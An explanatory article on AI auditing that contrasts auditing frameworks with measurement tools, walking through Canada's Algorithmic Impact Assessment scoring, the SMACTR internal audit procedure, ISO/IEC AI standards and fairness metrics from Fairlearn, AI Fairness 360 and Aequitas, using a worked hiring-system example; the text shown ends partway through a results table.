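# Auditing frameworks and auditing tools for AI: how they differ and how they are used together

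## What an AI audit is, and what frameworks and tools contribute to it

An AI audit is a structured, independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a standard fixed in advance. Companies commission audits before they release a product, regulators use them to check whether a system obeys the law, and journalists and academics conduct them as outsiders, often without the company's consent. Auditors use frameworks and tools. An auditing framework is a protocol that sets out who examines what, in what steps and against which standard. An auditing tool is software, or a conceptual model, that measures, assesses or visualises one or more properties of the system. Researchers, companies and public bodies have published dozens of each. They disagree about which should come first, and about whether either does much good without legal powers to enforce it.

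### The parts of an audit

An employer that receives several thousand job applications a year might buy a system to screen them. The system scores each application and forwards the highest scorers to a recruiter, who never sees the rest. Accountants have long experience of what an examination of such a system needs. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, names five elements of an "assurance engagement", as accountants call it: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. An AI audit has much the same elements under slightly different names.

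The subject of the hiring audit could be the scoring model, the whole product as recruiters use it, or the vendor's development department. But according to ICAEW's *The five elements*, a subject is appropriate only if someone can identify it and evaluate it consistently against the criteria. "Our use of AI in recruitment" would probably not meet that condition, but "the scoring model for warehouse jobs, as it ran in March" would.

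The baseline is the law, standard, policy or principle against which the auditor judges the subject of the audit. For the employer, it might be discrimination law, an accuracy target, or the employer's own published principles on AI. The verdict depends on the choice, because a system can meet its accuracy target and still reject older applicants at a rate that a court would find unlawful. AI auditors have less settled baselines than accountants do. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) count the lack of standardised metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and note that existing frameworks differ in scope, metrics and method.

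ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry of the European Union Agency for Railways, uses the definition from the international quality-management standards, which requires that auditors not be responsible for what they examine. An organisation may therefore audit itself, provided the auditors are outside the team in question. Diakopoulos (2026) similarly argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the value of an internal audit depends on the internal unit's power and independence, and that "evaluation" or "assurance" would be a better word when the product team does its own checking. In AI, an evaluation now usually means a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, which can supply evidence for an audit but is not itself an audit.

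Evidence may also come from source code, system logs, design documents or interviews with engineers. The auditor weighs the evidence and reports an opinion to someone who needs one, such as a board, a regulator or the applicants. The audit itself ends with that report. As Diakopoulos stresses, it produces information that other people have to understand and act on.

### Three older practices

Modern financial auditing began in Britain with the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844. Under this law, a company's directors had to give investors audited statements. Shareholders could not watch the managers of a large company and wanted someone independent to check the books. In the 1980s, auditors shifted their emphasis from verifying past transactions to assessing whether a company's processes kept its risks under control. Many AI auditors now assess developers the same way.

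Safety audits grew out of the dangerous workplaces of nineteenth-century Britain. A safety auditor uses checklists, interviews and other methods to check whether a business follows its own policies and the law in practice. AI auditing borrowed this mix of methods. It also borrowed an interest in how organisations behave, because most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling rather than from a broken part. Safety auditors belong to established bodies or hold their certificates, but AI auditing has yet to build such institutions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes standardised training and accreditation for AI auditors as still nascent. Safety auditing also has a well-known weakness, which is that auditors can treat it as a box-ticking exercise and give people a false sense of safety.

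In social science, an audit is an experiment to detect discrimination. Researchers send out testers who differ only in a trait such as race, and record how landlords or employers treat them. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) connects these studies with algorithm audits, which Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014. An algorithm audit tests an algorithm instead of a landlord or employer, and the auditor varies the inputs and compares the outputs.

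Rivals of American Airlines had done something similar much earlier, as the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa recounts in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). They noticed that flights were missing from the search results of SABRE, the airline's booking system, and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". Metaxa also notes that a company under financial audit has to hand over its records, whereas an AI auditor typically works from outside, without the developer's cooperation.

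### Frameworks and tools

Mökander, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguished frameworks from tools in 2021. They were writing about ethics-based auditing, in which the baseline is a set of ethical principles, and about systems that make decisions with little or no human involvement. They define a framework as the protocol for a particular auditing procedure, specifying what the auditor examines, who audits and by which standards. They define a tool as a conceptual model or software product that helps someone measure, evaluate or visualise properties of the system. Both definitions also apply to audits against a law or a technical standard, because neither requires the baseline to be ethical.

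The four authors reviewed frameworks from governments, such as the strategies and guidelines published by Australia and Dubai, and from data protection authorities, which extended their existing privacy procedures. Most of these frameworks centre on an impact assessment, a structured description and rating of the effects a system may have on people and their surroundings. One summary lays out the assessment in eight steps. The tools came from academic researchers and from data scientists in companies, and typically rest on a mathematical definition of a principle such as fairness. The authors were concerned that organisations often use these tools in isolation.

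An auditor who uses a good framework to examine the hiring system has to work out whom it may affect before testing anything, and this includes people outside the obvious groups. In 2016, Cathy O'Neil described a woman who could not get a job because a data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode and put an alleged crime in her file. Comparing men with women, or one ethnic group with another, would not have revealed that harm. Someone also has to decide whether the vendor, the employer or an outsider checks the vendor's data sources, which software cannot settle because it is a question about duties.

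To calculate each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the system forwards, the auditor needs the applications, the system's decisions and a program (a spreadsheet would do for a small employer). If the rate for women is far below the rate for men, the auditor has a finding that a careful reading of the vendor's design documents could easily have missed. Someone still has to judge whether a gap of that size breaches the baseline, and whether sex was the right comparison to make, rather than age or disability.

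### Auditing the organisation or auditing the system

In 2023 Mökander also distinguished process-oriented audits from technology-oriented ones. A process-oriented audit examines how an organisation builds, tests and manages its AI systems. At the hiring vendor, the auditor would read the testing records and interview the people who chose the training data. A technology-oriented audit examines what a system does by giving it inputs and studying the outputs. Here the auditor would submit pairs of applications that differ in one characteristic, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with human employers, and compare the scores.

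Verma and colleagues, who adopt this contrast, explain that an auditor can test outputs without the provider's approval but needs the provider's cooperation to examine processes. Evidence about processes can show why a system misbehaves, for instance because its training data left some people out, whereas output tests reveal little about causes. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's published but incomplete source code, argues that the vast majority of audits of online platforms infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs, and so give only limited insight into how it works.

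Mökander's main worry was that the two strands of research were both flourishing but researchers in each seldom engaged with the other. That still seems largely true. Kim and colleagues repeat the observation in 2026, and *A Code-Level Audit of X*, from November of that year, still describes internal audit frameworks as a separate line of work. Conflicting definitions of "audit" make the problem worse. In the Penn Engineering interview, Metaxa defines an AI audit as a way of understanding a system without direct access to its internals, which would rule out process-oriented audits. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for technology-oriented work and call the combination of both "assurance", partly because "audit" sounds punitive. The 2026 book *Auditing AI*, as quoted by Diakopoulos, defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that pertain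 to an AI system, which leaves room for both. ESC Center's *Auditing AI Book Released* lists Metaxa as one of the book's eleven authors, so even one person's usage can vary with the occasion.

Frameworks and tools can each contribute to both process-oriented and technology-oriented audits. SMACTR, an internal audit framework by Raji and colleagues, includes a stage for testing the system itself. Kim and colleagues supply a maturity matrix, a rubric for rating, among other things, how well an organisation followed good practice at each stage of a system's life. The matrix is a tool under the 2021 definitions, and much of what it assesses is process.

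### Where the boundary blurs

In 2022, Minkkinen and colleagues sorted published work on AI auditing into frameworks and tools to see how much of it could support continuous auditing, meaning automatic checks in near real time. They defined a framework as a conceptual model that presents a set of components and their relations, and a tool as something that can be applied in practice to audit some aspect of AI systems or their use. They reported 22 frameworks and 13 tools, but a row-by-row count of their list gives 23 and 15.

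These definitions conflict with the earlier ones. Mökander, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi count conceptual models as tools, whereas Minkkinen and colleagues treat a conceptual model as the defining feature of a framework. Some of the individual classifications also look odd. The accounting firm PwC's Responsible AI toolkit was classified as a framework, while the AI Ethics Impact Group's scheme, which the group itself calls a framework, was classified as a tool. Minkkinen and colleagues concede that the distinction may be hard to see in practice.

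capAI best illustrates how loosely the terms "framework" and "tool" are used. It is a procedure for checking an AI system against the European Union's AI Act, from design to retirement, and consists of an internal review protocol, a summary data sheet and an external scorecard. Minkkinen and colleagues counted it as a tool. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) call it both a conformity assessment procedure and a governance tool in the abstract of *capAI*. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as a tool, while *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), a law article, credits Floridi and colleagues with a "conformity assessment framework". Mökander, Taddeo and Floridi contributed to both the 2021 definitions and capAI, so ignorance of the distinction cannot explain the loose usage.

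By those definitions, capAI is a framework that contains one or two tools. Without it, the auditor would lack an order of steps and a worked-out baseline. An auditor who lacked only the program that calculates selection rates would still know what to examine but would not have the rates.

A document can be a tool or part of a framework, depending on how it is used. In 2020 the European Commission's expert group on AI published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist that covers seven requirements. A vendor's engineer who goes through it alone before a product launch is using it as a tool, mostly as a reminder. But if the employer will buy the hiring system only after an outside auditor works through every item and reports the answers, the list supplies the audit's baseline and much of its procedure. The same is true of a model card, a short document in which developers report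 a model's intended use and test results. Kim and colleagues class it as a tool, although it measures nothing by itself. A rule that every card must give results for each group of applicants and name the person who checked them would make the template part of a protocol.

Other researchers call frameworks tools. The OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?* classifies tools as technical, procedural or educational, and counts risk management frameworks as procedural. Kim and colleagues mention impact assessments as governance tools, and Ojewale, Raji and colleagues (2024) include aids for setting standards in their survey of 390 audit tools. This usage isn't wrong, but an employer who hears that a vendor "used an auditing tool" cannot tell whether somebody ran one calculation or an independent auditor followed a full procedure.

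People disagree about where an audit should begin, and this matters more than their disagreement over terminology. Some start with the framework, because auditors need to settle which harms matter and who is responsible for them before they can choose well what to measure. Others start with measurement, because a vendor can claim to follow any principle that nobody can test. A third view places the tools inside a framework, so that every test serves a step in the procedure and the steps are based on evidence. Critics doubt that any combination of frameworks and tools achieves much unless auditors have access to the system, are independent of the company they examine, and have some way to get their findings acted on.

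## The case for starting from a framework: audits built on impact assessment

People who would start an audit from the framework rely on an observation from safety engineering that serious failures often happen in systems whose parts all work. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The landing legs gave a brief false signal as they unfolded. Engineers knew about the signal, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, so the program treated it as a touchdown. The sensors and the program both worked as specified. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, discusses the crash in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and makes the same point about software-related accidents in general. In 2020 Dave Lauer called the habit of looking first for a faulty component the "fallacy of the broken part".

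Automated decisions about people can fail the same way. Australia's government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The program divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. It did the arithmetic correctly, so a tester who checked it against its specification would have passed it. But benefits depended on what people had actually earned in each fortnight, so anyone with irregular work could receive a demand for money they did not owe. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

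For the employer that buys a system to screen job applications, the equivalent mistake might be the choice of what to predict. Suppose the vendor trained its model to pick the applicants past managers would have hired. The model could do this almost perfectly and still be the wrong one, because the past managers had preferences the employer would not want to repeat. An auditor who starts by measuring accuracy has already accepted the vendor's definition of the task. So the auditor should first find out what the system is for, who decided that, and whom it affects.

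This is a good argument against testing a system only on its own specification. It is weaker against an auditor who measures what happens to people, because outcomes can also reveal that a requirement is wrong. But that auditor still has to know which people to look at, and defenders of frameworks would say this is why an audit should start from one.

### The eight steps

The eight-step summary of the procedure that Mökander and his co-authors found in most frameworks comes from the Information Accountability Foundation, a research organisation that works on data governance, which published it in 2019. The employer's audit would go roughly like this:

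1. Describe the purpose of the system. "Find applicants who can do warehouse work safely" is a purpose that an auditor can use, and "improve recruitment" isn't.
2. Define the standards or verifiable criteria for the assessment. These might include discrimination law and a maximum rate of wrongly rejected applicants.
3. Disclose the process, with a full account of the data and the parties involved. If the vendor buys scraped personal data from a broker, the auditor should learn it here.
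4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment, including people outside the obvious groups, such as an applicant whom the system confuses with someone of the same name.
5. Evaluate whether the benefits, and the risks that remain after mitigation, justify using the system at all.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent the system is.
7. Document the results and the considerations behind them.
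8. Reflect and evaluate again at intervals, so that what the employer learns goes back into the system.

Most auditing tools belong to the sixth step. The second step determines what they should measure, and the fourth determines for whom. The order is slightly odd, because the auditor judges whether the benefits justify the system in step five but only tests how reliable it is in step six. A careful auditor would presumably return to step five after seeing the test results. Step five also requires comparing the system with the alternatives. A 10 per cent error rate, for example, is an improvement if recruiters, tired from reading several thousand applications, get 20 per cent wrong.

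### From environmental law to data protection

This procedure is much older than AI ethics. *Putting AI ethics to work*, a review of ethical frameworks and tools for AI, traces it to the environmental movement. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969–70 introduced environmental impact statements, and many other countries passed similar laws. Environmental impact assessments then added future consequences, public consultation and review, so that people living near a planned dam, for example, could contribute to the decision before construction. From 1972 to 1995, the US Office of Technology Assessment assessed new technologies in a comparable way to give politicians early warning.

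Privacy impact assessments appeared in the mid-1990s and drew on environmental impact assessments. In 2007 the UK Information Commissioner's Office published a handbook on conducting them. In Europe the practice then developed into the data protection impact assessment, now part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In this assessment, an organisation documents how it processes personal data, identifies the risks with checklists, records what it will do about them, and repeats the review. Two of the data protection authorities' practices carried over well to their AI frameworks. France's authority, CNIL, requires organisations to describe the context in which they process data. The UK authority recommends an independent ethical evaluation of software bought from vendors, which would cover the employer's case.

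Mökander and his co-authors warned that frameworks that developed from data protection tend to cover little besides privacy. The hiring system, for example, could keep every application confidential and still unfairly reject older people.

An impact assessment differs from an audit, though people often confuse the two. The people responsible for a project usually write the assessment themselves, before or during the work, and much of it is a forecast. *Putting AI ethics to work* connects the two by noting that auditors need records to examine and that AI developers often leave no traceable log of their decisions. A good impact assessment provides that log. It also commits the developer in writing to a purpose and a list of affected people, which an auditor can later compare with the finished system.

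### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government has turned the impact assessment into a calculation. It launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit or permit. Before putting such a system into use, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The directive defines the assessment as a framework, while the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, describes it as a risk assessment tool. Under the 2021 definitions, the questionnaire is a tool and the directive is the protocol around it.

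The current version, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover six areas, and the answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions as of spring 2025. Officials must say whether they considered a non-automated process, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether variables could act as proxies for protected characteristics, how long the effects of a decision could last, and how badly it would hurt someone if the system wrongly overlooked them. The mitigation questions, worth at most 77 points, cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. They include whether the department logs cases where staff override the system and whether clients can challenge a decision.

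The calculation has two steps. If the mitigation score is below 80 per cent of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score. If it is 80 per cent or more, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score:

current score = raw impact score × 0.85, if mitigation score ÷ 77 ≥ 0.8

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, then gives the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0 to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50, Level III (high) from 51 to 75, and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100.

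Suppose a federal department wants to use the screening system for its own warehouse jobs. The scores below are invented, but the maximum scores are official.

| Area | Maximum | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 32 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | 10 | 7 |
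| De-risking and mitigation measures | 67 | 54 |
| **Mitigation score** | **77** | **61** |

The mitigation score is 61 ÷ 77, or 79.2 per cent, which just misses the threshold, so the department gets no deduction. Its current score is 95, or 56.2 per cent of 169, which puts the system in Level III. With one more mitigation point, the mitigation score would be 62 ÷ 77, or 80.5 per cent. The department would then deduct 14.25 points from the raw score, leaving 80.75, or 47.8 per cent, and the system would fall to Level II.

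The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and it only helps systems in the lower part of their band. A system can drop from Level III to Level II, for example, only if its raw score is 99 or less. A department also cannot earn the deduction by promising to do what its level requires anyway. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, carrying out the required measures does not change a project's level, and only a new assessment with updated information can.

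The level matters because it determines the department's duties. In its 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attached these duties, among others, to each level:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice plus published documentation | Notice plus published documentation |
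| Human role | System may decide without direct human involvement | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Under those rules, the single mitigation point in the invented case would have determined whether a person had to make the final decision on each applicant. The government amended the directive in June 2025 and said it aimed to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable, and improve testing and monitoring. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), had proposed a public notice at every level, approval by an assistant deputy minister at the two lowest levels, and a record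 of complaints and human overrides. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level. Other duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, outcome monitoring, and a way for people to challenge decisions.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the answers can still influence what they build or buy, and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers match the actual system. They must also revisit the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

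One part of the questionnaire supports the framework-first argument. Officials have to state whether they have tested the system's performance for people of different gender, age, race, language or disability, and whether any differences they found are justified. The form ensures that someone plans the test and is accountable for the result, but it prescribes no metric or limit and leaves the measuring to others.

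### SMACTR: an audit inside the company

A government can make its departments complete a form, but a company that builds AI systems may have no such obligation, and outsiders usually can't see its design documents before launch. Raji and colleagues designed SMACTR in 2020 for this situation. The name stands for the five stages of an internal audit: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Before release, a team inside the company but separate from the product team audits the system against the company's own declared principles.

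During scoping, the auditors read the product requirements and work out what the system is supposed to do and where it could cause harm. They write a social impact assessment and an ethical review of the intended use. They can object to the product at this point, before anyone has spent much on it.

In the mapping stage, the auditors draw up a stakeholder map of who builds the system and who has a stake in it, and they interview the staff involved and keep a record of the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a system could fail, with the likely causes and consequences, and ranks the failures. At the hiring vendor, one entry might be that the system wrongly treats gaps in a carer's employment history as a sign of unreliability.

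Artifact collection means gathering the documents that the product team should have kept. Auditors use a checklist to request model cards and datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains. Missing documents can be as informative as those supplied. Before running any tests, auditors may find that nobody at the vendor can produce a record of the training data.

Only the testing stage requires technical tests of the system. The auditors look for failures with difficult or hostile inputs, focusing on the risks they ranked highest during mapping. They record the results and draw up a risk chart that combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity. On this chart, a frequent but harmless fault may rank below a rare one that takes away people's livelihoods.

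In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the expectations they set at the start. They write a plan for reducing the risks and a summary report, and compile the documentation from the whole process into a design history file. Such files come from the medical device industry, where manufacturers have to show how they arrived at a design. The company then decides whether to launch.

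Four of the five stages consist mainly of reading, interviewing and writing, and SMACTR's defenders see its value in these stages. A team that went straight to testing would have to guess which inputs matter. No standard test set includes the carer's employment gap, so someone had to think of it. But the same company employs the auditors, chose the principles and makes the final decision. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an organisational interest with the people they audit. SMACTR gives auditors a procedure for raising and recording objections, but no power to stop a launch.

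### What the international standards add

Canada's questionnaire applies to federal departments, while any company can choose to adopt SMACTR. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published three standards meant to work across countries and industries.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation has to assess risks, assess how its AI systems affect people and society, carry out internal audits, have its leadership review the results, and correct what went wrong. An outside body can certify that it does all this. The certificate covers the organisation's management, not any particular product. A vendor could hold one and still sell a screening system that discriminates, as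 long as its routines for finding and correcting such problems met the standard.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on the impact assessment itself, including when to conduct one, its scope, whom to consider, and how to document both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Because it is guidance, organisations cannot be certified against it. It probably helps auditors mainly by making different vendors' assessments easier to compare, since vendors who follow it will produce assessments with similar contents.

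ISO/IEC 42006 followed in July 2025 and applies to the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including what their auditors need to know and how they should plan an audit. Under the general rules, a certifier may not consult on a management system it certifies. The new standard begins to fill the gap in training and accreditation that Kim and colleagues described.

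All three are published standards and are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. None sets a limit for error rates or differences between groups, so an organisation has to choose and justify its own criteria, as in the second of the eight steps.

### Who checks the answers

The weakness of all these procedures is that people fill in the forms about their own work. A Canadian department that wants to launch a system soon has a reason to describe its effects as "moderate". It can also benefit from not knowing the answer to a question, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs officials in that position to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can make the system look less risky than it is. If the department in the invented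 case lacked the answers to data questions worth 12 points, its raw score would fall from 95 to 83, or 49.1 per cent, and the system would move to Level II. A few questions have an explicit "unsure" option, including one on bias in the training data, but most do not.

Defenders reply that only insiders can answer many of these questions. An outsider can't tell from a system's outputs why a department bought it or which alternatives it rejected. The answers are also subject to checks. A named senior official is responsible for them, the department must be able to provide documentary evidence, and journalists and campaigners can examine the published results.

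Projects at Level II or above also undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Experts in the field assess the questionnaire and its supporting documents for integrity of content, technical soundness and ethical considerations (Government of Canada, 2025). The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist*, an archived form, rightly has reviewers check whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level.

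These safeguards probably catch careless answers better than self-serving ones. Whether a system needs peer review depends on its level, which depends on the answers that the reviewers would check. A department that understates a system's risks enough to reach Level I therefore avoids the people most likely to notice. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used on employment insurance claims show a raw score of 30 under an earlier version of the questionnaire. The score may well be right, but it put the system in Level I, where no independent expert had to confirm it.

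The scores can also look more exact than they are. Officials choose between "moderate" and "high" impact, and the questionnaire converts their choices into points and produces a total such as 56.2 per cent. The weights behind the points are judgements. In an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the "System" area contributed nothing to the maximum raw score of 126. It now contributes up to 17 points of 169. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that studies privacy and AI governance, reports that the officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress.

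The scoring produces some strange results. The impact area covers rights, health, livelihoods and whether anyone can reverse the decision, yet it counts for at most 52 points, three fewer than the data area. A system with the maximum in both "Impact" and "Decision" and nothing elsewhere would score 60 points, or 35.5 per cent, and land in Level II. Even the most serious effects on people are therefore not enough on their own to reach Level III, although in practice such a system would almost certainly collect points for its data and algorithm as well. Consultation has even less weight. A department that consulted nobody could score 67 of 77 mitigation points, or 87 per cent, and receive the full deduction. This is a considerable departure from environmental assessment, from which the method descends and in which public participation was central.

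The best defence of the score is that it serves to sort projects, so that a system that refuses benefits gets a different level of scrutiny from one that suggests appointment times. Four broad bands may be good enough for that, and any sorting rule has borderline cases. Without a score, officials would make the same judgements about weight and severity in their heads, where nobody could criticise them. Because Canada publishes its maxima and thresholds, anyone can find the oddities above and argue for different weights. This defence is fair as long as people treat the level as a minimum, but it fails once a department starts trying to earn its sixty-second mitigation point.

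The third objection is that it is unclear where the checking should end. If the department's assessment needs a peer reviewer to vouch for it, someone should presumably vouch for the reviewer. ISO's arrangements have the same structure with more layers. The vendor assesses its system, a certifier audits the vendor's management, a national accreditation body assesses the certifier, and the accreditation bodies evaluate one another. At each step the checkers are further from the system, and the last ones may never have seen it.

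Financial auditing has always had this problem, and investors live with it. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and placed it under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The chain of checks ended at a fallible public authority that answered to elected politicians. Defenders of AI frameworks can argue that each further check only has to make a false report harder to sustain, and that it will do so if the checkers have something to lose and different interests from the people they check. Mökander and his co-authors suggested that auditors as well as system owners should lose their licences when a system fails, but most AI auditors do not need a licence.

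An additional reviewer also needs a standard to compare the answers with. Ashley Casovan, who worked on Canada's directive, told members of parliament that departments had looked for the acceptable standard, "the bar that they'd need to meet", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Nobody had developed one. Without a standard, the reviewer of the hiring system can confirm that the department tested for differences between groups and thought the result acceptable, but can only add a second opinion on whether the result was acceptable.

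People who would start from measurement think a test that anyone can repeat is a better basis for an audit. Defenders of frameworks answer that someone still has to vouch for the choice of test, including which groups it compares.

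## The case for starting from measurement: how tools test, explain and visualise a system

People who would start an audit from measurement accept that someone has to choose the test, but they argue that outsiders can correct a bad choice. If an auditor publishes the hiring system's results for men and women, a critic who thinks age matters more can run the same calculation by age, provided the data are available. By contrast, if a department calls its system's effects "moderate", a critic who disagrees can only object to the description.

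Testers can also often examine a system without the company's consent. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did so in their 2018 Gender Shades audit, which found high error rates for darker-skinned women in commercial face-analysis systems. Test results also need not depend on what a company says about itself. Even if the hiring vendor published excellent principles, supplied every document an auditor asked for and held a certificate for its management system, a count of the applicants its system forwarded could still show that most were men.

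This independence is limited when the vendor supplies the log of decisions, because the auditor must then trust the vendor, at least until someone checks the log against the applications. An outsider can avoid this by submitting invented applications, but the results may not apply to real applicants if they differ from the invented ones. Even so, it is harder for a vendor to fake several thousand consistent decisions than to tick a favourable answer on a form.

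### Two verdicts on the same 400 applications

A metric is a defined calculation that turns a system's behaviour into a number. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the auditor knows which of them are qualified. The auditor can then calculate several metrics from a few counts.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 70 |
| Selected applicants | 80 | 52 |
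| Qualified applicants among those selected | 70 | 49 |
| Selection rate | 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40 | 52 ÷ 200 = 0.26 |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified whom the system selects) | 70 ÷ 100 = 0.70 | 49 ÷ 70 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified whom the system selects) | 10 ÷ 100 = 0.10 | 3 ÷ 130 = 0.02 |
| Accuracy (share of correct decisions) | 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80 | 176 ÷ 200 = 0.88 |

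The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here it is 0.26 ÷ 0.40, or 0.65. US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, and New York City's hiring law also relies on impact ratios. The system does badly by this measure, but qualified men and qualified women have the same 0.70 chance of selection. An auditor who looked only at this true positive rate would find nothing wrong, and one who looked only at accuracy might even conclude that the system works better for women.

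Most of the gap in selection rates arises because half of the men are qualified but only 35 per cent of the women. The rest arises because the system selects one in ten unqualified men but only about one in 43 unqualified women. If it had selected unqualified women at the same rate as unqualified men, it would have selected 13 of them instead of 3, and the women's overall selection rate would have been 0.31. So roughly 9 of the 14 percentage points come from the difference in qualifications, and 5 come from the system's higher selection rate for unqualified men. A vendor who defended the system by citing its equal true positive rates would omit this second difference, because those rates cover only qualified applicants.

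The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the system were equally likely to select men and women, a difference this large would occur only about three times in a thousand. But if a small employer had 20 applicants of each sex and the system selected eight men and five women, the impact ratio would be even lower, at 0.63, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

Unlike the selection rate, the true positive rate depends on a judgement about who counts as qualified. If "qualified" means that past managers would have hired the person, the two equal rates of 0.70 show only that the system reproduces the managers' preferences equally well for both sexes. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a guide to one of the main toolkits, uses job screening as an example and tells users to examine this label before calculating anything with it. The employer also never sees how rejected applicants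 would have performed, so someone has to assess at least a sample of them by other means, such as having experienced recruiters read their applications without knowing the system's decision.

Totals can also mislead. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, but only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed one against men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The auditor of the hiring system should therefore repeat the calculation for each type of job, although each calculation will then cover fewer applicants.

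### What the toolkits compute

The figures above need only a pocket calculator. Toolkits become useful when an audit covers a dozen groups and several metrics, and has to be repeated for a new version of the model every month. Three of the best-known toolkits were first released between 2018 and 2020, and all three are free.

Fairlearn is a Python library that started at Microsoft and has had independent governance since 2021. The user supplies the true outcomes, the system's predictions, and a sensitive feature such as sex. Its MetricFrame component splits the data by that feature, calculates any chosen metric for each group, and reports the differences and ratios between groups. By default it compares the highest value with the lowest, so the user doesn't have to decide in advance which group is at a disadvantage. Fairlearn can also plot several candidate models on one chart, with performance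 on one axis and fairness on the other.

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a Python library developed by IBM researchers. Its first version had more than 71 metrics and nine methods for reducing bias. The user has to name a "privileged" group and a favourable outcome. The toolkit then subtracts the privileged group's rate of that outcome from the other group's, so a negative number means the other group receives it less often.

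Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, is both a library and a web page where people who can't program can upload their data. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) defines bias as a disparity, which is one group's metric divided by a reference group's. The user chooses a tolerance, τ, and a group passes if its disparity lies between τ and 1/τ. If τ is 0.8, the disparity must be between 0.8 and 1.25.

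Applied to the 400 applications, with men as the privileged or reference group, the toolkits would give these results:

| Toolkit | Metric | How it works | Result | Value at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Demographic parity ratio | Lowest selection rate ÷ highest | 0.65 | 1 |
| Fairlearn | Equalised odds difference | Larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates | 0.08 | 0 |
| AI Fairness 360 | Statistical parity difference | Women's selection rate − men's | −0.14 | 0 |
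| AI Fairness 360 | Equal opportunity difference | Women's true positive rate − men's | 0 | 0 |
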